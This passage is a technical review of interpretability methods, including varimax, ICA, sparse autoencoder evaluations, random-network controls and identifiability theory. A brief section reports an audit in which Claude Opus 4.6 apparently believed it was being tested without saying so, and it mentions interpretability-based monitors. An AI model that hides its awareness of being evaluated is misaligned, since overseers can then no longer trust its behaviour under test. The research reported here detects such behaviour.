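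This is good evidence that the embeddings of natural images have a structure that rotation would disturb, but weaker evidence about features. Zhao and colleagues show that two clusters of points are enough to break rotational symmetry. ImageNet consists of images that people sorted into classes, so the structure reflects the choice of images as well as the network. A significant result also doesn't show that varimax finds the right axes, or that all k axes are meaningful.

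Zhao and colleagues prove that varimax recovers concepts, assuming that the concepts are perpendicular and their scores are independent. Under these assumptions, the concepts are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so ordinary PCA already finds them whenever their variances differ. Rotation can improve on PCA only if some variances are nearly equal or if the assumptions fail, for instance because the scores are correlated. Rotation did help in the two examples that Zhao and colleagues show, one picked by hand and the other drawn at random from 50 components. In the hand-picked example, the rotated component collected butterflies feeding on flowers, while its unrotated counterpart mixed furniture with animals.

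Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the components are useful, using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds. The background usually matches the bird, so a classifier can do well on average by looking at the background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. Zhao and colleagues split the embeddings into 50 components, used captions to find those that described a background rather than a kind of bird, and rebuilt each embedding without those components.

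| Embedding | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 components | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background components | 89.6% | 60.7% |

Compression to 50 components accounts for less than one of the 22.6 percentage points gained (middle row). Results varied on other datasets. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8% on photographs from wildlife cameras, but on a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened slightly.

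Zhao and colleagues did not remove unrotated components in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from varimax. Removing several perpendicular components removes the whole space they span, and the unrotated components might have spanned much the same space. The procedure also required knowing in advance that the background was the problem.

### ICA on language models

The 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M also included ICA, whose directions were no better than neurons. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that such results underestimate ICA because standard software works badly on language-model activations. A few tokens have extremely large activations, and a few components keep moving long after the others have settled. Liu and Han changed the fitting procedure in three ways:

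1. They scale every activation to length one before centring and whitening.
2. If some components have not settled by the end of the run, they accept the fit as long as 95% have, and flag the rest.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

With a million activations from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded on two layers. Scaling raised the number to eight, and adding the 95% rule raised it to ten. Scaling is a real improvement, but the last two layers pass only because the 95% rule is a looser criterion. Even when one run settles, another might settle on a different solution.

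ICA needs far less data than a typical SAE. Liu and Han note that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, random directions in the residual stream had nearly Gaussian scores. The atoms of public SAEs had higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest. ICA was bound to rank first because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are trained for sparse reconstruction, not kurtosis. The activations were also scaled to length one, so differences in their length can't explain the kurtosis.

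To find out what the components respond to, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from those that had settled in each model. Annotators read the text on which each component was most active, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. A component in GPT-2 Small labelled "gaming language" responded strongly to advice about when to fight a dragon, but hardly at all to a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found no clear interpretation for only eight. A second expert tested the 127 labels with further sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported.

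These success rates are high, and inventing sentences that should not activate a component is a stricter check than reading its top examples. But the annotators did not label SAE atoms, principal components or random directions under the same procedure, so the rates cannot show that ICA is better than these alternatives. Many of the labels are also simple, with 54 components responding mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. This may be partly because searching for high kurtosis favours narrow features over ones that depend on a whole passage. Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis usually need less preceding text (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50).

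Two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, compare methods. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few features whose average activity differs most between two kinds of text, such as world news and other news, and trains a classifier on those features alone. Across eight datasets, ICA consistently did better than PCA and was competitive with public SAEs.

The comparison with PCA is the most direct evidence here that the choice of axes matters. When both methods keep all d components, their scores are linear transformations of each other, apart from preprocessing, so a classifier using every component would have essentially the same information either way. An advantage for ICA with only a few components therefore means that concepts lie closer to the ICA axes. Having fewer features to choose from does not fully explain ICA's results, because small SAEs also did worse than ICA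 on the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han tested them.

The targeted probe perturbation benchmark trains a classifier for each topic, deletes the features most associated with one topic, and checks whether that topic's classifier gets worse by more than the others do. ICA did better than public SAEs when the benchmark deleted a small or moderate number of features. When it deleted more, SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han left PCA out of this test, and they warn that the results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

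### Sparse scores with perpendicular directions

Zimnik and colleagues' own method is called sparse component analysis, like Chen and Rohe's, but it makes the scores sparse instead of the loadings. In its linear form it solves

minimise ‖X − ZWᵀ‖² + λ₁‖Z‖₁ + λ₂‖WᵀW − I‖², where Z = XU.

The matrix U computes the scores from the activations, and the columns of W have length one. The last term penalises components that are not perpendicular. Without that penalty, the objective resembles that of an SAE with no activation function and fewer atoms than dimensions. The full version also weights the rows of X so that periods of low activity count too.

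The L1 term separates processes that are active at different times. Suppose two processes each last 100 milliseconds and have a score of 1 while active. On the correct axes their scores add up to 200, however much they overlap. After a 45° rotation, every millisecond with any activity contributes √2, so if the processes overlap for τ milliseconds the total is

√2(200 − τ).

This is below 200 when τ exceeds 58.6. Above that value, the sparsest axes are the sum and difference of the two processes, so the method mixes them. Zimnik and colleagues consider this acceptable because there is little reason to call two processes separate if they nearly always coincide in an experiment.

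On the recordings from reaching monkeys, sparse component analysis explained practically the same variance as PCA with the same weighting, but each of its eight components was active mainly in one stage of the task. In a second analysis, Zimnik and colleagues compared several methods on a measure of how far each component is confined to one stage. Sparse component analysis scored 1.30, PCA followed by varimax 1.12 and ICA 1.05. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative scores or loadings, also scored 1.30 but captured much less variance. Varimax is close enough to sparse component analysis that they include it in their software as a fast approximation.

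They also analysed one artificial network, a recurrent network that had learned fifteen tasks. One task was to remember a direction and report it later, and another was to report the opposite direction. Earlier research had shown that such networks reuse a small number of computations across tasks, but individual units in this network were active in many tasks, so the computations could not be identified from single units. Some sparse components followed the relevant stimulus through either of two input channels, others followed the decision, and others changed abruptly at the signal to respond. PCA separated these roles less clearly. This interpretation fits earlier findings about such networks, but it rests on comparing the components' activity with the tasks, without an intervention to confirm what each component does.

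The penalty on overlapping directions mattered when Zimnik and colleagues set the number of components too high. Without it, the method split the activity during outward and return reaches into largely separate components, although an independent measure showed that the two overlapped considerably. ICA, which has no such penalty, produced the same error.

### The limit of d components

All of these methods return at most d components, so if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some features will not have their own component. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) cites this limit and PCA's requirement that directions be perpendicular as reasons to use an SAE instead. Zimnik and colleagues likewise do not expect their method to be particularly informative where neurons use an overcomplete sparse code.

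A hypothetical layer shows how serious the limit is. Suppose it has 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 Small, and represents 10,000 features along random directions. A component can usually be perpendicular to at most 767 of them, so it responds to at least 9,233. Most of these responses are weak, though, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Suppose also that each feature is independently active on 0.2% of inputs, with a value of 1 or −1, so that about 20 are active at once. A component that points exactly along one feature then scores about ±1 when that feature is active, with interference of about √20 × 0.036 = 0.16 from the others, so nearly all the inputs with its strongest scores would contain that feature.

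Kurtosis could also help to find this component. When features outnumber dimensions, Han and Zhang's formula for the kurtosis along a direction becomes

3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ aⱼ²)².

Here aⱼ is the direction's inner product with feature j, and κ, the kurtosis of each feature, is 1/0.002 = 500. The formula gives about 5.7 along one of the features and about 3.15 along a random direction. Liu and Han measured the same pattern, with random directions close to Gaussian and SAE atoms well above them.

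A single component can therefore represent one feature fairly cleanly despite superposition. The greater problem is that 768 components are too few for 10,000 features to have one each. A feature without its own component contributes only slightly to many scores, so an analyst is unlikely to notice it. This may also be why SAEs caught up with ICA when the perturbation test deleted many features.

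The human labels fit this account, but they do not show how much the real components mix features. One feature would dominate in the strongest examples, so a component could have a convincing label and still respond weakly to thousands of other features.

Liu and Han also compared each ICA component with the most similar atom in a public SAE. Most similarities were moderate, but some were strong and some very weak. In GPT-2 Small, a component for the word "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest atom, well above the roughly 0.15 typical for the nearest of 30,000 random directions. But a component that blended five perpendicular atoms equally would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. A moderate cosine can therefore mean either an imprecise match to one atom or a blend of several.

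Two of Liu and Han's examples suggest that some components match a single atom and others blend several. For the "after" component, the nearest atom was also the most active atom on the component's strongest example, which points to a match. A component in Gemma for accusations of bad behaviour had almost the same cosine with its nearest atom, 0.43, but that atom ranked only 33rd on the component's strongest example, which fits a blend better. Liu and Han compared each component only with its nearest atom; comparing it with combinations of atoms would help show how common each case is. They accept the limit on the number of components, and recommend ICA as a first look at a layer that takes little compute, before training a larger dictionary.

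## Are the features of sparse dictionaries interpretable?

A larger dictionary avoids the limit of d components, but nobody can read all of its features. At one minute per feature, one person working full-time would need about 130 years to read the 16 million that Gao and colleagues learned from GPT-4's activations. Researchers therefore have language models describe the features and check the descriptions, which gives an average interpretability score for any dictionary. Most of the dispute over SAEs is about what this score is evidence for.

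### Scoring a description

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to describe individual neurons. One language model writes the description and another uses it to predict the activity on other text, as in the 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M. The score depends on the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Because this takes a lot of computation, Heap and colleagues and many others use simpler yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the model judges whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

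Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of detection:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active, and have GPT-4o-mini write a short description.
2. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
3. Give the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini and have it predict, for each passage, whether the feature is active.
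4. Take the share of correct predictions as the score. Guessing gives 0.5.

A description can score highly even if it is far too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis results, but its description is "sport". The model correctly picks all 50 passages that activate the feature, but also picks 5 of the 50 random ones because they are about other sports. The score is 0.95, which is excellent by the standards of this literature. However, half of the test passages activate the feature, compared with perhaps one in 1,000 ordinary passages. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would fit the 100 that activate the feature and 9,990 that don't, so only about 1% of the passages about sport would activate it.

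A yes-or-no score also does not measure how strongly the feature activates. Since it depends only on when the feature is active, it cannot show whether the network uses the feature or learned it in training.

### The early results

The first results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features scored higher on interpretability than neurons, principal components and ICA directions. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 14, without telling the rater which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

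In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they fixed its code entry at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a rating because it shows that the direction affects the model's behavior. But they chose the example for its clarity, so it does not show how many other features behave this well.

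The gap between features and neurons may also partly reflect the models and tools of 2023. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate defines a job broadly. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as natural growth rather than an arbitrary mixture. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. If it holds up, the claim that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons will no longer be much of an argument for SAEs.

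### Testing whether features are useful

If a feature represents a concept, it should help detect the concept or change the model's behaviour. *SAEBench* (2025) collects tests of both kinds and has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Liu and Han tested detection with sparse probing, which trains classifiers on a few features at a time.

RAVEL tests whether editing an SAE code can change one attribute of an entity while preserving the others. For example, a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The test computes SAE codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which entries to copy from Tokyo's code into Paris's, and passes the altered activation to the rest of the model. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the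 others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

This test examines features in groups rather than one at a time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* to find features for a city's country. It selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in a ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and 2,828 in a TopK SAE of the same size. Changing the country by editing a fifth of the dictionary does not show that any single feature represents "France".

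Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that one can trust at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
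| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In targeted probe perturbation, the noise is almost as large as the score. The noise is lower when 500 features are deleted, but the score fell as the SAEs trained, so an almost untrained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Chanin advises against using this test at all. These problems weaken Liu and Han's comparison of ICA with SAEs on this test, but not their comparison of ICA with PCA, which used the more reliable sparse probing.

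Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Small improvements that a paper reports for a new kind of SAE may therefore be due to chance unless it averages over several training runs.

### Simple probes and simple steering

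An SAE that scores well on SAEBench may still not be worth training, because a simpler method might work as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the activations, using 113 datasets. The researchers chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. For example, if a concept already has its own feature, a probe should need less data to find it. SAE probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary methods and picked the most promising method for each dataset, performance did not consistently improve.

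Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' messages and tested them on data that included kinds of messages not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. Probes on a small number of SAE features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of messages. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. One likely reason for such results is that an SAE discards whatever its sparse code fails to reconstruct, while a linear probe can use every direction in the layer.

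AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it follows the instruction, and on whether it includes the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't make up for incoherent text by mentioning the concept constantly. Simple baselines did better than SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

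Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that part of the problem lay in the labels. AxBench took its SAE features from a public collection with automated descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the tags that users of Stack Exchange forums had given their posts, such as "baseball":

1. For each feature and tag, measure how well the feature's activity on a post predicts the tag.
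2. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that probably have little effect on the model's output.
3. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.
4. Choose the steering strength separately for each pair, where AxBench had used one strength for all features.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. The paper adds that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions.

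This suggests that AxBench underestimated what some SAE features can do. It is less encouraging about automated descriptions, since the features worked partly because they had better labels. Relying on labelled data also gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they don't need any. Anyone who has labelled posts can compute a steering direction without an SAE, for example by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

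Hoang and colleagues found another reason why a feature with a clear description and a real effect on the model may not offer a dependable way to control it. They removed the same feature in many different contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction. For instance, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word has to raise the score of a different word each time. Features for facts such as a city's country had more orderly effects, though these too usually spread over several directions.

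### SAEs on random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They used a standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability needs the same kind of control, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

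The experiment on random language models by Heap and colleagues was such a control. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
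- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored more clearly below the trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

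A random transformer can have readable features because its input is text. The network always gives a token the same embedding, and some trace of that embedding survives in the residual stream. An SAE can then find a direction for a word such as "because", which a language model can easily describe. Fresh noise breaks the link between a token and its embedding, which would explain why the score fell to chance. Heap and colleagues consider this kind of explanation plausible but leave the mechanism open. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own.

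Their other measurements support the simple account. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the feature and 3 bits if eight tokens do so equally. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. The two kinds of network therefore had different features with similar scores. An average score counts a feature for one word as much as a feature for an idea, so anyone comparing a trained network with a random one should also check what the features respond to.

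Heap and colleagues also cite an experiment on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to preserve. Language may be unusually easy for a random network.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the first, the atoms were fixed random directions, drawn with the same covariance as the activations. In the second, the atoms could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the atoms. The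 table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 atoms, of which 160 are active on average.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Atoms near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

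The average description score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose atoms were kept near their random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones, and that passing standard tests does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion about the tests seems right, but "match" is too strong. No single restricted SAE equals the trained one in every column. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at RAVEL in 20 of 30, with only three seeds each. Some of the ties are also uninformative. On layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, the score expected from an edit that changes nothing. The 0.03 gap between trained and random atoms in one-feature probing is smaller than the 0.035 that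 Chanin considers reliable when comparing two single runs on the same layer.

Atoms that stay near their random start can also turn considerably towards a feature. A vector of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an atom has almost no chance of being able to coincide with a given feature, but its cosine with the feature can still be about thirty times that of a random direction. Raising the minimum cosine with the start to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68, though this limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction.

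The description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The random atoms and the atoms near their random start both had a fully trained encoder, so their good descriptions are not very surprising. The random encoder is the more relevant control for this score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even so, one might have expected none of its features to be interpretable, since each responds only to a random direction in the layer.

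Reconstruction quality is also an unreliable guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and every feature equally common. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, and almost all the recovered features were common ones.

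A high interpretability score does not show that a feature came from training, and an SAE can score fairly well without having learned all of its parts. Researchers still have to check whether a given feature would also appear in a random network and whether the trained model uses it.

### Finding unknown concepts

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In nearly all the disappointing comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect or steer. They could then collect labelled examples and train a method for that purpose, which unsurprisingly outperformed a general dictionary. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidate concepts without needing labelled examples.

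This is a good reply to Kantamneni and colleagues and to AxBench, but the random controls remain a problem for some uses. A social scientist who wants to know how two sets of documents differ can use a feature that merely reflects the text, because the text is the object of study, but an auditor who wants to know what a network has learned can't rely on such a feature, because it might also appear in a random network. The auditor has to treat it as a hypothesis and test it by other means. How well SAEs generate hypotheses therefore also depends on how often those hypotheses pass such tests, which average description scores don't measure.

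### Current practice

The largest laboratories have moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on AI safety, and that it would measure its progress on concrete tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple difference between activations was enough.

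Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the fact that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

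Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a study on predicting which features will steer a model, and the June issue has a note on SAEs for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

One newer tool is an autoencoder whose code is text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Nobody has to label the descriptions, because they are already sentences. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true,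 so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

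## Does sparsity remove the rotation ambiguity when features outnumber dimensions?

When features outnumber dimensions, sparsity can remove the rotation ambiguity by determining both the dictionary atoms and their codes. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions for this in detail, but the ambiguity under continuous rotation returns when the features themselves are continuous. Varimax and ICA don't apply here, because they need at least as many dimensions as features. A feature can have a clear description even when many others would fit the data equally well.

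### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Let K be the number of atoms and k the largest number that may be active on one input. Suppose that two different codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, reproduce the same activation. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent: a weighted sum of them is zero although the weights are not. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms for which this can happen,

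spark(W) = min { ‖v‖₀ : Wv = 0, v ≠ 0 },

where ‖v‖₀ is the L0 of v. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active atoms.

The three unit vectors at 120° to one another in a plane add up to zero, but any two are independent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. If codes may not be negative, however, those with two active atoms are also unique. The only way to change a code without changing the activation is to add the same amount to all three entries, which would make the zero entry either negative or positive, and if it were positive, all three atoms would be active.

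Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark cannot exceed d + 1. Random directions reach this limit, so in 768 dimensions a code with up to 384 active atoms would be unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard. A large spark also does not protect against noise, because two very different codes may still produce almost the same activation.

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two different atoms of length one:

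μ(W) = max |wᵢᵀwⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

Low coherence implies a large spark. Suppose s atoms are dependent, with weights v₁, …, vₛ, and let vᵢ be the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product of the weighted sum with wᵢ is zero, so vᵢ must cancel the contributions of the other atoms. Each of those is at most μ|vᵢ|, and there are s − 1 of them, which gives 1 ≤ (s − 1)μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique if

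k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that under this condition, minimising the L1 norm also finds the code with the smallest L0, so a search that is NP-hard in general becomes easy.

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when atoms outnumber dimensions. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that

μ ≥ √( (K − d) / (d(K − 1)) ).

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations. For any dictionary of that size, the bound is √(3,328 / (768 × 4,095)) = 0.0325, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms, but their SAEs used 40. Even 15 is optimistic, because it assumes that the atoms are spread out as evenly as possible. With 4,096 random directions, the largest overlap among the 8.4 million pairs is about 0.19, which reduces the guarantee to three active atoms.

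The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which every pair of atoms overlaps by the maximum amount and all the overlaps reinforce one another. Shi and colleagues point out that when atoms greatly outnumber dimensions, coherence arguments can only cover k up to about √d, and that stronger properties can certify larger values.

The best known of these is the restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced. A dictionary has it at level δ < 1 if

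(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. In words, any 2k atoms are nearly perpendicular as a group. Two codes whose reconstructions differ by r can then differ by at most r/√(1 − δ), so a little noise changes the code only a little. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition once d is of order k log(K/k). For 40 active atoms out of 4,096 this is about 185, before multiplying by an unknown constant, so 768 dimensions may well be enough. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 80 atoms out of 4,096, so nobody can check a particular dictionary by going through them all.

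### Why sparse data can determine the atoms

In an SAE, training has to find the atoms too. In the simplest case, k = 1, all activations lie on K lines through the origin, one for each atom, and rotating the atoms would move them off the lines. With k = 2, the activations lie in planes. A single plane does not determine its two atoms, because any two different directions within it span the same plane, so the rotation ambiguity remains. But if atom 1 sometimes occurs with atom 2 and sometimes with atom 3, the two planes intersect in the line along atom 1. Larger values of k work in the same way. If two atoms always occur together, no intersection separates them, and the ambiguity remains.

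Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass (2010) studied which dictionaries minimise the L1 norm of the codes while reproducing the data exactly. Their main probabilistic result covers dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions and low enough coherence. It assumes that code entries are non-zero at random and that the non-zero values are Gaussian. With on the order of K log K samples, where K is the number of atoms, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum. No small rotation improves on it, though a better solution might exist further away.

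Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright (2012) removed the requirement of low coherence. They proved that on the order of d log d samples determine the atoms of any invertible square dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling, when the codes are random and sparse. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds the atoms when each input uses at most about √d of them.

Both results need K = d, so neither allows for superposition. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015) allow more atoms than dimensions. They assume that codes with k active atoms are unique when the dictionary is known, that the data contain no noise, and that there are enough samples for the different sets of k atoms. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k active atoms is then the true one, up to order and scale. This result requires a lot of data. There are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 atoms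 out of 4,096, and no dataset could include them all.

These theorems compare the true dictionary only with others of the same size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) drop that restriction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume every activation is an exact sum of at most k atoms with non-negative coefficients, and that ‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 whenever v has at most 2k non-zero entries. They also assume every set of k atoms occurs with sufficiently varied codes. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that satisfies the same inequality can reproduce all the activations with fewer than k active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than K atoms must use at least 2k of them on some input.

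They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents a single word for both. To describe a tree without a sidewalk, that person needs the new word and another one meaning "no sidewalk", so the invented word soon stops making descriptions shorter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be evidence against its premises, since SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. The premise that every combination of features occurs is false for language, where some features imply others and many never appear together.

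### What a one-step encoder can recover

An SAE is further restricted because it must compute its codes with one linear map and an activation rule. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the transposed decoder as its encoder. Its input activations are sums of known, non-negative features. If the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as they did in some of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong. For example, when the three vectors at 120° have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation's inner products with them are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the SAE returns the code (0.3, 0, 0), which omits two of the three active features.

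The example combines two separate problems. The first is that subtracting 0.3 from each value leaves the activation unchanged, so no method could distinguish (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.2, 0) using the activation alone. The second is that the SAE's encoder misses the sparse code. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) is the only non-negative one with at most two active atoms that reproduces the activation, and a sparse solver would find it, but the SAE's code leaves an error half as long as the activation.

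Different encoder weights would not help. The encoder computes the first entry from the activation's inner product with some fixed vector e. For this entry to always be right when atom 1 occurs with either atom 2 or atom 3, e must be perpendicular to both atom 2 and atom 3. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. TopK has the same limitation, because it selects which entries to keep but does not change their values.

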